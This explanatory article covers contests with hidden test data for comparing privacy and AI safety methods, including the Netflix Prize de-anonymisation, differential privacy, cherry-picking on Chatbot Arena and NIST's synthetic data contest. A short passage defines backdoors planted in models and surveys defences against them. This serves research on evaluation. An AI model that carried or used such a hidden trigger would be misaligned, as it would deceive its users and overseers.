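# Public contests with hidden test data for comparing AI safety and privacy techniques

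## What a shared held-out challenge is

A shared held-out challenge is a public competition in which independent teams submit methods for the same task and an organiser scores them all on test data the teams have not seen. Researchers use these contests when published results for rival techniques conflict. In AI safety and privacy research, the techniques include ways to generate artificial records that protect the people in the original data, defences against attackers who try to misuse an AI model, and methods for searching a model for hidden faults.

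Suppose a hospital network wants outside researchers to study its patient data without seeing any patient's record. It finds two papers on generating artificial patient records. One reports that its method beats all rivals on census data. The other reports the same for a different method on credit card transactions, using a different accuracy measure and a looser privacy setting. Even if both teams were honest, each chose the data, the rival methods and the accuracy measure, and each probably knew how to tune its own method better than the others. The hospital network therefore still can't tell which method would do better on its patients' data.

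A contest takes most of those choices away from the authors. All entrants work on the same task, with the same development data (the provisional data) and the same definition of a good result. The organiser withholds the final test material so that nobody can tune a method to it. This material is usually a further set of data (the sequestered data), but in some contests it is a set of attacks. The entrants are independent teams, and each brings the method it knows best, so no method depends on a competitor to run it well. Someone other than the entrant computes the score. A team's entry is what it hands in, whether code, a model or a dataset. Each entry is one implementation of a technique, so a bug can make a good technique score badly.

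In a recent example, MOSTLY AI (2025), a company that makes software for generating artificial data, offered $100,000 in a contest that ran for 50 days. Each team received a real dataset and had to produce a new one with the same size, structure and statistical patterns. The company held back some of the original records, and an entry failed if its rows were significantly closer to the released records than to the unreleased ones. Rows from a generator that has learned general patterns should be about equally far from both sets, so being closer to the released records is a sign that the generator memorised its training data. Entrants had to publish their code, and it had to finish within six hours on a standard machine. They could use any open-source library, including MOSTLY AI's own, which shows that an organiser can be independent of the entrants and still have a stake in the field.

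### What it is not

In a public benchmark, anyone can see the test data, and a method's developer usually runs the test. The developer can run it many times and report only the best result. Some benchmarks are closer to contests because their maintainers keep the answers private and score uploads on a server all year round. They lack only a closing date, so it makes sense to count them as contests, though entrants who can resubmit indefinitely can use their scores to learn about the hidden answers.

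In a red-team exercise, only the attackers compete. The organiser provides a system, and the attackers try to make it fail. This produces a list of failures, and perhaps a ranking of the people who found them, but it doesn't compare defences. If the organiser instead has the same attackers test one defence from each of five teams, with the same limits on time and attempts, the exercise also becomes a contest between defences.

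Bug bounties pay outsiders for reporting flaws. A company might offer the same reward for the same kind of flaw in two of its products over the same months. Nobody controls how much effort goes into each product, so the one with fewer reports may only have attracted fewer people looking for flaws. This case falls outside the definition because the number of reports doesn't show which product is safer.

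Replication means that a second team repeats a published experiment to see whether the result holds. It is hard to distinguish from a shared challenge when one laboratory runs five published methods on fresh data that none of the methods' developers had seen. Such a study has a common task, hidden data and an outside scorer, but it lacks independent entrants. The laboratory chooses the settings for five methods it did not build, so the developers of the lowest-ranked method can object, sometimes correctly, that the laboratory ran it badly.

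### Synthetic data, defences and attack success rates

Synthetic data are artificial records that keep the statistical patterns of a real dataset. A program models patterns in the real table, such as how age, postcode and diagnosis are related, and uses them to generate new rows. No row is supposed to be a real patient, but counting diabetics by age group should give roughly the same result in the synthetic table as in the real one. These two aims conflict because following the original very closely also reproduces its unusual people, while blurring everything to protect them makes the data useless.

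In AI, a defence is a measure that helps a system resist attempts to make it misbehave. It may be a filter that screens requests, further training that teaches the model to refuse, or a second model that checks the first model's answers.

The usual measure of a defence is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that achieve their stated goal. If attackers make 1,000 attempts to extract a secret from a chatbot and 30 succeed, the rate is 3 percent. But if those attempts were ten tries at each of 100 secrets, and the 30 successes revealed 30 different secrets, the rate per secret is 30 percent. Two papers could report these two figures for the same defence. One benefit of a contest is that everyone has to count the same way.

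### From speech recognition to the Netflix Prize

The design came from American research on speech and language. In the 1960s John Pierce of Bell Labs reviewed machine translation research for the US government and was unimpressed, and funding stopped for many years. Charles Wayne, a programme manager at the defence research agency DARPA, restarted it in the mid-1980s by putting evaluation first. Church and Hestness (2019), in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, argue that no other kind of programme could have won American funding at the time. DARPA set the tasks, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US measurement agency, prepared the hidden test data and scored the results. The linguist Mark Liberman calls this arrangement the common task method. In an abstract for the 2011 annual meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS),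 he wrote that DARPA had organised most of its speech and language research this way since 1987. The method began as a safeguard against fraud and turned out to be a very good way to help researchers understand one another's work. Church and Hestness agree that the field is better off, but they also see a risk of "mindless metrics", where a paper needs a better score and nobody asks why the method works.

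Prize contests later opened the same design to the public. The best known is the Netflix Prize. On October 2, 2006, Netflix, then a DVD rental service, offered $1 million to whoever could improve its film recommendations by 10 percent. It published about 100 million ratings by some 480,000 subscribers for teams to learn from. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, recounts that Netflix kept about three million more ratings secret for scoring. The contest ran for nearly three years, produced a winner, and greatly influenced research into recommendation, but the data Netflix had released caused trouble.

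Netflix had replaced its subscribers' names with numbers. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, showed that this gave little protection. Someone who knew eight of a subscriber's ratings and their dates could identify that subscriber's record in 99 percent of cases, even if two of the ratings were wrong and the dates were off by up to two weeks. For 68 percent, two ratings with dates correct to within three days were enough. Narayanan and Shmatikov then compared the data with the public ratings of a few dozen Internet Movie Database (IMDb) users and matched two of them with high statistical confidence. One record contained strong hints of the person's politics and religion.

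The 99 percent success rate and the two matches out of a few dozen measure different things, so they don't conflict. The first assumes that the attacker already knows some of the target's ratings and that the target is in the data. The second depends on what a handful of people happened to post, and some of them may never have been Netflix subscribers. Narayanan and Shmatikov call the second result a proof of concept and say it implies nothing about the share of IMDb users an attacker could find.

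Netflix had told entrants that the data were also "subject to perturbation", meaning small deliberate changes. Narayanan and Shmatikov checked this against the rating histories of two acquaintances and found 1 changed rating out of 306 for one, and at most 5 out of 229 for the other. They also point out that Netflix could hardly have changed the data much more, because heavy changes would have destroyed the correlations contestants were there to study.

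The privacy failure could also have damaged the contest. Anyone who identified a subscriber and obtained that person's full ratings would have some of the hidden test answers. Narayanan and Shmatikov estimated that knowing the true ratings of a little over 1 percent of subscribers would improve a team's score by about the gap between first and twentieth place in November 2007. The rules gave some protection by requiring a winner to submit the algorithm for inspection.

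In August 2009 Netflix announced a second contest that would add demographic data about its customers. Staff at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, objected. According to the agency's closing letter, Mithal (2010), Netflix suspended the plan and promised to give any later dataset only to researchers who had agreed by contract to limits on its use. The FTC took no position in the letter on whether Netflix had broken the law. A lawsuit under the federal law on video rental records also pushed Netflix to suspend the plan, according to the Associated Press' *Privacy issues nix Netflix movie-picking contest* (2010).

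A contest about private data creates a privacy problem of its own. The usual design keeps the sequestered data secret so that scoring is fair, but gives the provisional data to anyone who signs up. Keeping the sequestered data secret does not protect the people whose information is in the provisional data.

People disagreed from the start about what an organiser should do about this. In *An open letter to Netflix from the authors of the de-anonymization paper* (2010), Narayanan and Shmatikov regretted the cancellation and recommended an online system, in which analysts query the data without ever receiving a copy, together with a newer idea called differential privacy. Dan Kaminsky, a commenter on the letter, replied that people would simply scrape whatever an online system released, and that the only real remedy was to vet a small group and bind them by contract. Both views still have supporters.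 NIST required a proof of differential privacy for entry to the synthetic data contest it began in 2018. NeurIPS (2026), a large machine learning conference, accepted 16 competitions for this year, including one on synthetic humanitarian surveys, which its title describes as a closed evaluation on unreleased United Nations microdata (records about individual people or households).

### Differential privacy

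Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change the probabilities of an algorithm's outputs. NIST describes it as a way to quantify the risk to individuals when their information appears in a dataset. The definition compares two datasets, D and D′, which are identical except for one person's data. M is an algorithm with some randomness in it, such as a generator of synthetic data, and S is any set of outputs it might produce. M is differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets and every S,

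Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The chance of getting a result in S from the data with your record is at most e^ε times the chance without your record, plus δ. The same limit holds if the two datasets are swapped. S can be any set of results, so the limit covers any result you might fear, including one from which an attacker would draw a conclusion about you.

The number ε (epsilon) is the privacy budget, and it is easy to misread because it is an exponent. For ε = 0.1 the factor is about 1.1, so including your record can make any result at most about 10% more likely. The factor is about 2.7 for ε = 1 and about 2,981 for ε = 8. Suppose a result would have a 1 in 10,000 chance without your record. Ignoring δ, including your record can raise that chance to 1.1 in 10,000 at ε = 0.1, 2.7 in 10,000 at ε = 1, and almost 3 in 10 at ε = 8.

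The same factors also limit how sure an attacker can become that your record was in the data. If the attacker starts out thinking it is 50-50, then by Bayes' rule, and again with δ at zero, seeing the output can raise that belief to at most 52.5 percent when ε is 0.1, 73 percent when ε is 1, and 99.97 percent when ε is 8. An algorithm with an ε of 8 may leak far less in practice, but the guarantee alone does not rule out the attacker becoming nearly certain.

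The δ (delta) is an allowance for failure, and it has to be very small. An algorithm that picks one of the n people in the data at random and publishes that person's whole record satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n, even though it destroys someone's privacy every time it runs. Careful users therefore set δ far below 1/n.

Official descriptions sometimes overstate what differential privacy guarantees. NIST's page for the *2018 Differential Privacy Synthetic Data Challenge* says that synthetic data from a provably private generator "won't contain any information that can be traced back to specific individuals". Differential privacy only limits how much more likely one person's data can make any output, and the strength of that limit depends on ε and δ. NIST's current guidance on judging such claims is *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (2025), by Near, Darais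 and colleagues.

The hospital network described at the beginning would want to know ε and δ for both papers before comparing their accuracy, because a method with a looser privacy budget may add less noise and look better for that reason alone. It would want the same information about a contest. The announcement of MOSTLY AI's prize gives no privacy budget and relies on the distance between synthetic and real records, a test that can detect copying but doesn't limit what a more inventive attacker might infer.

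## How results are cherry-picked and which contest rules prevent it

Cherry-picking means reporting selected results as if they were the full set. A team that builds a generator of artificial patient records might test it on six datasets, beat its rivals on three, and publish only those results. Every number in the paper would be true, but readers wouldn't know about the other three datasets.

Cherry-picking differs from both fraud and honest overfitting. A fraudulent team reports results it never got, which an outsider can catch by rerunning the code. A team that overfits honestly hides nothing, but it adjusts its generator after each look at the same test records, so the generator comes to suit those records and does worse on others. Fresh test data expose this. To stop cherry-picking, someone has to find out what else the team tried or take away its choice of what to report beforehand.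 Researchers can cherry-pick without bad intent. A researcher who gets a poor result often suspects a bug, changes something and runs the test again, but few do that after a good result.

### The choices open to an author

Research on backdoors shows how much freedom authors have in choosing how to test their methods. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a model during training and that a particular input, called the trigger, later activates. Abad, Krček and colleagues (*SoK*, 2025) surveyed 183 papers on defences against backdoors, nearly all from nine leading AI and security conferences, and recorded how each paper tested its defence. They then ran 15 of the defences in about 3,000 experiments.

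The choice of dataset alone can decide which defence looks best. More than 73 percent of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, two collections of small images, while only about 20 percent of the papers used ImageNet-1K, which has over a million images in 1,000 categories. In the new experiments, two defences called PDB and NAD gave the best overall results on MNIST and on CIFAR-100, a harder dataset related to CIFAR-10, but both failed on ImageNet-1K. A third defence, Metasift, held the attack success rate on ImageNet-1K to about 1 percent while the model still classified roughly 66 to 80 percent of ordinary images correctly, but on CIFAR-100 it cut that accuracy to about 12 percent. The developers of any of these three defences could make it look best by choosing which dataset to use.

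Authors also choose which metrics to report. About 65 percent of the papers at AI conferences and 80 percent at security conferences report the attack success rate, but only 48 and 39 percent, respectively, report how accurate the model remains on ordinary inputs. A defence can achieve a very low attack success rate even if it makes the model useless on those inputs.

Authors also choose which attacks to test their own defence against, usually between one and five. None of the five most common attacks in the survey is newer than 2021, and only about 58 percent of the papers consider an adaptive attacker, one who knows the defence and adjusts to it. The rival defences that papers most often compare against also date from 2021 or earlier, and readers can't easily see how much tuning they received. Abad and colleagues recommend either using default settings for every method or putting the same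 effort into tuning each one.

In privacy research, an author can also choose the privacy budget at which to compare methods. A generator might win at ε = 8 and lose at ε = 1, and a paper can show only the first result. Finally, most methods involve random choices, which are set by a number called the random seed. Changing the seed can change the score, and the author decides which seeds to use and which runs to publish.

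We can't tell from this how often authors cherry-pick, because the survey covers only what papers contain and nobody outside a team can count the experiments it left out. Habit and the computing time needed for broader tests may explain many of the narrow choices. The new experiments took more than 170 days of computing time. Abad and colleagues admit that their selection of 15 defences out of 183 "can still be considered cherry-picked". They also ran every defence on its default settings, which they think probably made several look worse than they are.

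A contest can take all these choices away from the author, though each rule leaves something open.

| Author's choice | Contest rule | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | The organiser chooses the data and hides the final test set | The data may suit one kind of method |
| Metric | The organiser publishes the scoring formula before the contest opens | Entrants may neglect whatever the formula leaves out |
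| Privacy level | Every entry must meet the same ε and δ | The order may differ at another ε |
| Random seed | The organiser runs each entry on several seeds and averages the scores | Some chance variation, which shrinks with more runs |
| Tuning effort for rivals | Each team enters and tunes its own method | Teams differ in skill, time and computing power |
| Strength of the attack | The same independent attackers test every defence, with equal time and attempts | The attackers may be weak, or know some defences better than others |
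| Runs to publish | Each team names one final entry and the organiser publishes every final score | Teams can still try many versions before they enter |

### The best of ten runs

Suppose a method's true average score is 70 and its score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the runs are independent and normally distributed, the best of ten will on average be about 1.54 standard deviations, or 3.1 points, above the true average. An author who reports only the best of ten runs will therefore report about 73.1 on average.

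Now suppose a rival method is exactly as good and the author runs it once. All eleven runs come from the same distribution, so each is equally likely to score highest, and the author's method has a 10 in 11 chance of winning, or 91 percent. Each additional run helps less. Taking the best of two runs adds 1.1 points, and taking the best of a hundred adds about 5.

This much variation is realistic. When Abad and colleagues repeated one experiment ten times, the attack success rate fluctuated strongly for more than half of the defences they tested. Reporting the average of all ten runs removes the bias, and in the example that average has a standard deviation of only about 0.6 points.

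Hidden test data also help against cherry-picking. A team may still train ten models privately and enter the one that scores highest on the provisional data. The organiser then scores that model on new data, so luck on the provisional data doesn't improve its final score. If the model really was better than the other nine, it keeps that advantage.

### Why a contest's ranking counts as evidence

The argument for trusting a contest has five premises:

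1. All entries meet the same data, metric and limits.
2. Nobody could fit a method to the final test.
3. An outsider ran and scored the code.
4. The organiser published every final result.
5. The task resembles real use.

If they all hold, the ranking is evidence about the techniques behind the entries.

When a contest tests entries under different conditions, the ranking reflects those conditions as well as the methods. For example, a defence may win because its attackers gave up sooner.

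If entrants can tune their entries to the final test data, for instance because repeated scores have leaked information about it, the ranking partly measures that tuning and may change on new data.

If entrants run and score their own code, they have all the choices they would have in an ordinary paper, and they could also commit fraud. An outsider who runs the code instead also finds out whether it works for anyone else. *Landseer* (Sharma, Torres-Arias and colleagues, 2026) examined 35 techniques for making machine learning more trustworthy and brought 11 of them into a common testing framework. It checked both whether each program reproduced its published results and whether it could exchange data with the others, so the 24 left out did not all fail to reproduce their results.

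An organiser who leaves out some final results can make a technique that failed five times out of six look like a success. Even a sound ranking may not help if the task is unlike real use. A hospital network may learn little about patient records from a contest on census data, because a rare diagnosis can matter more than the overall averages in patient records.

Even if all five premises hold, the winning score is probably too high. The top entry ranks first partly because the limited set of test tasks happened to suit it, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated its size on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming tasks with results for 173 models. They repeatedly drew smaller samples of the tasks, ranked the models on each sample, and measured how far the winner's score on the sample exceeded its score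 on all 500. After scaling the result to 500 tasks, they concluded that luck accounted for about 0.9 points of the two leaders' tied score of 79.2 percent. The top score had risen 13 times in 2025, and 7 of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. Across 14 benchmarks, the estimates ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points.

This error comes from having too few tasks, so keeping them private doesn't remove it. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes about four times as many. An easier remedy is to score the leading entries again on a second hidden set. An organiser can also announce a leading group instead of a single winner. Xu and colleagues put 13 models in the leading group on SWE-bench Verified.

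### Meta's 27 private variants

A contest can also allow cherry-picking if its rules let entrants see their scores before deciding what to publish. The best-documented case is Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. A statistical model turns the votes into ratings, much like those in chess. The site resembles a contest in that outsiders judge all models in the same way and on new questions, though it has no closing date.

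Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some companies had tested many unreleased variants of their models on Chatbot Arena under false names and did not have to publish the scores. They counted 27 variants from Meta between January and March 2025, shortly before it released its Llama 4 models. In the same period, they counted 10 from Google and none from academic laboratories. Meta's total was 43 with the separate image leaderboard included.

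To test how much this practice can raise a score, they entered one model twice under two names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. They also simulated the practice, but the paper gives two figures for the gain. The main text reports about 50 points from testing 20 variants, while a summary reports about 100 points from testing 10.

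LMArena, which runs the site, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It pointed out that the error margins of the two identical copies overlapped, so the gap was ordinary noise. It said the claimed gain of 100 points came from a simulation with an arbitrary spread of scores, and put the true figure at about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes. It added that even this gain would fade as the published model collected new votes. It also said that its testing rules had been public since March 2024 and that any company could test variants. It had tested nine for Cohere. Cohere employs many of the paper's researchers and enters its own models on the site, so both parties have a stake in the dispute.

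In a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, the operators add that the simulation confused picking a lucky score with picking a better model, and that helping companies find their best model is part of a benchmark's job. They are right that luck is not the problem, since new votes remove it for the same reason that sequestered data do, but companies still get unequal numbers of tries. If two companies are equally good at building models, and one enters the best of 27 variants while the other enters the only one it made, the first will usually rank higher even if every score is exact. Nobody else can see the 26 lower scores that would explain why.

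The operators had at first replied that they publish a score only for the model a company releases. The programmer Simon Willison objected on his blog that a company could still try dozens of models and quietly withdraw all but the best. The rule also did not always work. In April 2025 the operators said, in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, that Meta's listed entry was a version customised to please human voters and that Meta should have made this clearer. They then added the version Meta had released to the public.

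Readers should make less allowance for 27 hidden variants than for 27 independent tries, because variants of one model tend to get the same questions right and wrong. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) calculated that 27 variants are equivalent to between 5 and 19 independent tries, depending on how alike they are. They also checked 394 cases on another site, the Open LLM Leaderboard, in which one company's model ranked just above another's. In 391 of them, the lead was too small to be statistically convincing, even with no allowance for hidden variants.

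Arena has since changed some of its rules. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, as updated in April 2026, nobody can stop the test of a public model once it has begun, and Arena will release the score. A company can still test several unreleased variants, receive the results privately and withdraw the models. If it later releases one, Arena marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes have come in. The new votes correct for a lucky score, but some companies can still test more variants than others. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score permanently, including those of private variants, and to set a public limit on variants, such as three at a time.

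### Selection by organisers and sponsors

Contest organisers can also cherry-pick results. *Position* (2026), a paper on claims of record performance, collects earlier findings that rankings change with the choice of tasks and datasets, and even with the prompt format. An organiser who chooses the metric after seeing the entries can therefore influence who wins, perhaps without meaning to.

Late changes to scoring can have good reasons. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records two in the autumn of 2026. The first revised a score for how well a model responds to correction, which had given credit for fixing a mistake after a user complained but none for getting the answer right the first time. The second replaced a score for recovering from failed computer commands with one that counts the failures, and many models changed places. Both look like improvements, but Arena already knew the results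 when it made the changes, and it wrote that the old correction score had failed to capture an advantage of the newest frontier models. Arena published its reasons, so readers can judge the changes for themselves. A contest for money needs stricter rules, because a late fix can change who gets paid. NIST, for example, changed a prize threshold in its first synthetic data contest.

Entries can also disappear from a contest. Singh and colleagues found that Arena had almost stopped showing voters 205 of its 243 public models, although its official list of retired models had only 47 names. Of the 205, 64 percent were models that developers had made available to download. Removing models this way can distort the ratings of those that remain, because the rating method needs enough matches to connect all the models. Arena now says it lists every retired model publicly.

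A contest's sponsor can also cherry-pick results. A company that sells a synthetic data generator can choose a metric on which its own product does well, or quietly drop a contest that a competitor is winning. A contest in which every entry failed may never lead to a paper, although the failure would be useful to know about. An organiser can prevent this by announcing the metric and a publication date before the contest opens, and by listing every team afterwards, including those that withdrew or failed.

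### Preregistration

Scientists in other fields use a different remedy for cherry-picking, called preregistration. Before collecting data, researchers file a dated public plan that states the question, the main measure and the analysis, so that readers can compare the plan with the paper. Medical researchers do this for clinical trials.

Preregistration makes authors commit to their choices in advance, but they can still choose an easy dataset and a weak rival method. In a contest, an organiser makes those choices and can change them later unless the rules forbid it. Preregistration is also easier to evade in computing than in medicine. A medical trial needs patients who haven't been recruited yet, but a computer experiment often uses data that anyone can download, so an author can run it privately, look at the result and then register the plan. A hidden test set prevents this because the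 author can't download it.

Preregistration by organisers works well alongside similar commitments by entrants. An organiser can preregister a contest's metric, exclusions and number of runs. For entrants, Yang and Chen suggest that a leaderboard's operators could ask each company to state how many candidate models it has and to provide a record of how it chose them before seeing any scores. They caution that a declared number alone doesn't prove that the company kept to it.

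## The NIST synthetic data contest of 2018–2019, from rules to results

From the autumn of 2018 to May 2019, NIST ran a contest for differentially private synthetic data generators that used most of the rules described above. NIST says nobody had previously benchmarked two competing approaches to differential privacy clearly against each other. Ridgeway, Theofanos and colleagues (2021) give the fullest account of the contest, including its mistakes, in *Challenge Design and Lessons Learned from the 2018 Differential Privacy Challenges*. They worked for NIST and Knexus Research, the company that supplied the technical lead, so they are judging their own contest.

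NIST's public safety research division, which wanted police and fire departments to be able to share their records with researchers, sponsored the contest. In the summer of 2018 it asked for written proposals and received 11 papers, of which only four met the minimum requirements. The main contest had three rounds, called matches, with up to $150,000 in prizes. Topcoder, a company that hosts programming contests, ran the leaderboard and the final scoring. NIST recruited ten experts in differential privacy to check the entries.

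### How a match worked

Each match lasted about eight weeks. For the first five weeks, teams worked on the provisional data, which they could download along with the scoring code and a simple example of a generator. Each team ran its generator on these data at three values of ε and uploaded the three synthetic datasets. Topcoder scored them against the real data and put the average score on a public leaderboard. Teams could upload a new attempt every four hours in matches 1 and 2, and every two hours in match 3.

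Entrants can easily cheat on a leaderboard like this. The score measures how close the synthetic data are to the real data, so a copy of the real data gets a perfect score. The organiser also can't tell from a finished file which ε the team used. In NIST's *Q & A Session for Challenge Webinar* (2018), the organisers told entrants that ε was on the honour system at this stage.

The organizers protected the leaderboard with a check called pre-screening. Each team submitted a description of its algorithm and a proof that the algorithm was differentially private, and at least three experts reviewed the submission during a weekly half-hour call. If they found a good-faith attempt without obvious errors, Topcoder multiplied the team's scores by 1,000. This raised the maximum score from 1,000 to 1,000,000, so a team that uploaded the real data without approval would rank below any approved team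 that got more than 0.1 percent of the maximum. Halfway through the contest, NIST paid $1,000 to each of the leading approved teams, which gave all teams a reason to write the proof early.

Over five weeks of trial and error, each time a team adjusted its generator in response to a score, the generator picked up a little information about the people in the data. The team's privacy proof didn't cover this leak. In a talk to researchers, NIST (2019) said it solved this by treating the provisional data as public and protecting only the people in the sequestered data. NIST's *Q & A Session for Challenge Webinar* (2019) compares this to an agency that has released anonymised data every year and is now switching to synthetic data. The agency can practise on its old releases but must fully protect the new data. Entrants could learn from the provisional data but could not hard-code the values that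 happened to occur in it, and the final generator had to build its output from the sequestered data.

In the last three weeks, the approved teams submitted their programs, packaged to run on another computer, with the source code, a guide to the code and an updated proof. Two experts read each entry and brought their concerns to the whole panel, which discussed them until it could pass or fail the entry. A team that failed could not win a prize in that match and retroactively lost its multiplier, but it could repair its method and enter the next match. The experts judged the algorithm because no single output can show whether an algorithm is differentially private, since even a sound method may by chance add very little noise in one run.

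Topcoder's staff then ran each program on the sequestered data. They repeated the runs until the variation in each program's scores was smaller than the gaps between teams' scores, so a team could not win through one lucky run. A senior NIST official decided the final ranking.

### The data and the privacy budgets

Bowen and Snoke (2019) list the data for each match in *Comparative Study of Differentially Private Synthetic Data Algorithms*. Both served NIST as experts or advisers during the contest.

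| Match | Data for development | Data for the final | ε on the leaderboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | San Francisco fire department calls, 2017 | The same department's calls, 2016 | 10, 1, 0.1 |
| 2 | San Francisco fire department calls, 2016 | The same department's calls, 2006 and 2017 | 1, 0.1, 0.01 |
| 3 | 1940 census, Colorado | 1940 census, Arizona and Vermont | 8, 1, 0.3 |

NIST included the generous ε of 10 in match 1 to encourage teams to enter. It lowered the budgets sharply in match 2 to separate the teams more clearly. For match 3 it consulted advisers from government and industry and chose levels close to those used in practice, including some that the US Census Bureau was testing. In every match δ could be at most 1/n², where n is the number of rows, which is about 2 in a trillion for the Colorado data.

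The fire department data had 32 columns, such as the type of call, the neighbourhood and the response time, and roughly 300,000 rows. The Colorado data were much harder to imitate, with 98 columns and about 661,000 rows, one for each person. The columns included age, sex, race, city, schooling, rent and wage income. For the final, NIST chose data from Arizona, with 293,999 rows, because they resembled Colorado's, and from Vermont, with 211,228 rows, because they were very different. A generator fitted too closely to the Colorado data would probably do badly on Vermont's.

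It is unclear how much of the final data in the first two matches was new to entrants. For match 1, Bowen and Snoke list the 2016 calls as the final data, but Ridgeway and colleagues write that the final used the 2017 calls, which entrants had already worked with. The rules, in Topcoder's *Differential Privacy Synthetic Data Challenge*, called for new random tests and mentioned data from other years only as a way to separate teams with close scores. For match 2, Bowen and Snoke list two final datasets, one of them from 2017, so anyone who had entered match 1 had probably seen much of it. Match 3 has neither problem. However, all the data in the contest were public, so NIST could keep secret only which part it would use.

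### How Topcoder measured accuracy

Match 1 had one accuracy score. Match 2 added a second, and match 3 a third.

The marginal score came first. A marginal is a table that counts how often each combination of values occurs for a few chosen columns. Topcoder's program picks three columns at random and makes this table for the real data and for the synthetic data, after dividing any column of numbers into 100 equal ranges. Let pᵢ be the share of real records with combination i, and qᵢ the share of synthetic records with the same combination. The total difference is

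s = Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

It runs from 0, when the two tables are identical, to 2, when they don't overlap at all. The score for the test is

S = 10⁶(1 − s/2)

Suppose the three columns are sex, school attendance and farm residence, and only four combinations occur. Their shares are 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent in the real data and 35, 30, 20 and 15 percent in the synthetic data. The differences are 5, 0, 0 and 5 percentage points, so s = 0.10 and S = 950,000. Half of s, here 5 percent, is the share of records that would have to change combination for the tables to match. Topcoder averaged the scores from many such tests, and used 100 for the leaderboard in match 3.

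A generator can get all the three-column tables right and still produce records that make no sense as a whole. The conjunction score, described in Topcoder's *TCO19 NIST Differential Privacy 2*, therefore uses longer combinations. The program picks about ten columns at random and a random set of allowed values for each. It then finds the share of records that meet all these conditions in the real data (fᵢ for test i) and in the synthetic data (gᵢ), and calculates

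dᵢ = ln(max(gᵢ, 10⁻⁶)) − ln(fᵢ)

Δ = √((1/N) Σ dᵢ²)

score = 10⁶ × max(0, 1 − Δ/ln 1000)

N is the number of tests, which was 300 on the leaderboard. Because of the logarithms, the score depends on the ratio of the synthetic share to the real share. If the synthetic share is half or double the real share in every test, each dᵢ has an absolute value of about 0.69 and the score is about 900,000. If it is off by a factor of 1,000 in every test, the score is zero. The minimum of 10⁻⁶ avoids taking the logarithm of zero, which is undefined.

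The income score was new in match 3 and imitated real research. For each city c, the program calculated the Gini index, a standard measure of income inequality, in the real data (G_c) and in the synthetic data (G′_c), then averaged (G_c − G′_c)² over the cities. It also ranked the cities by the pay gap between men and women in each dataset and averaged the squared differences in rank, (r_c − r′_c)². It converted each average into a score, giving higher scores for smaller errors, and the income score was the mean of the two. A team's final result in match 3 was its average over the three kinds of score, the three values of ε and the two states.

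Entrants had the code that generated the tests, but they didn't know which columns the final tests would use. This matters because a team with a limited privacy budget may be tempted to measure a few columns accurately and neglect the rest. If a team used its whole budget on ten of the 98 columns, those ten would contain only 120 of the 152,096 possible sets of three. A random test would fall entirely within them about once in 1,270 tries, so it would probably never happen in 100 tests. Teams could also omit some columns altogether, but they got zero on every marginal test that included a missing column.

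The income score, worth a third of the result, always used sex, city and wage income. Every entrant knew this and could gain by favouring those columns. Ridgeway and colleagues conclude that the random tests made such gains impossible, but that is true only of the marginal and conjunction scores. The winners, McKenna, Miklau and Sheldon (2021), report in *Winning the NIST Contest* that they gave the table for those three columns four to eight times the weight of an ordinary one, depending on ε. They write that teams that designed their methods around the scoring generally did better than teams that just tried to make good synthetic data. An agency that knows its users will study wages would want a generator to favour those columns, but the marginal and conjunction scores are a better guide for an agency that doesn't know how researchers will use its data.

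### The winning method

McKenna and colleagues called their generator NIST-MST. Any method for these data has to deal with the number of possible records, about 5 × 10²⁰⁵ for the Colorado table. The simplest private method would add noise to the count of every possible record, but almost all the true counts are zero, so the noise would swamp the few nonzero counts. NIST-MST avoids this by measuring a limited set of small tables and working out the rest from them.

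The program first selects the marginals. It uses the Colorado data to calculate how much each column reveals about every other column, a quantity called mutual information. It then links all the columns in a tree, a network without loops, choosing the links with the largest possible total mutual information. This is a maximum spanning tree, or MST. For each linked pair of columns, the program will measure a joint table. Nearly independent pairs don't need one, because the separate counts for each column are enough to estimate it. The program also adds some three-column tables where pairs alone gave poor estimates, and the table for sex, city and wage income.

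The second step is to measure these tables on the sequestered data, adding random noise from a normal (Gaussian) distribution to every count. The program does this in two rounds, first for single columns and then for the selected pairs and triples. The basic amount of noise depends only on the privacy settings:

σ = (√ln(1/δ) + √(ln(1/δ) + ε)) / ε

The tables in a round share the privacy budget, so each gets more noise than σ. The first round has 99 tables, because the team split wage income into two columns, and most of them get about ten times σ. With δ at 2 × 10⁻¹², each count has an error with a standard deviation of about 14 people at ε = 8, 106 at ε = 1 and 350 at ε = 0.3. An error of 350 hardly matters for the number of women in Arizona, but it can be larger than the population of a small town. After the first round, the program therefore merges all values whose noisy counts are below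 three standard deviations of the noise into a single "other" category.

The third step is to fit a model to the noisy tables, which contradict one another. McKenna and colleagues show this in a small example with about 1,000 census records and a lot of noise. One noisy table contained minus 21 women in the labour force. Two tables also disagreed on how many people were outside the labour force, with 443 in one and 458 in the other, when the true number was 347. A program called Private-PGM resolves such conflicts by looking for the probability distribution P that minimises

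Σ ‖M_C(P) − y_C‖²

Here y_C is the noisy table for a set of columns C, M_C(P) is the table that P would produce for the same columns, and the sum runs over all the measured tables. The solution is a graphical model, a compact description in which only linked columns depend directly on each other. In the example, the model removed the negative count and gave an estimate of 437 people outside the labour force. That is still far from the true number, but the total errors in the two tables fell by about 15 and 8 percent, with no loss of privacy.

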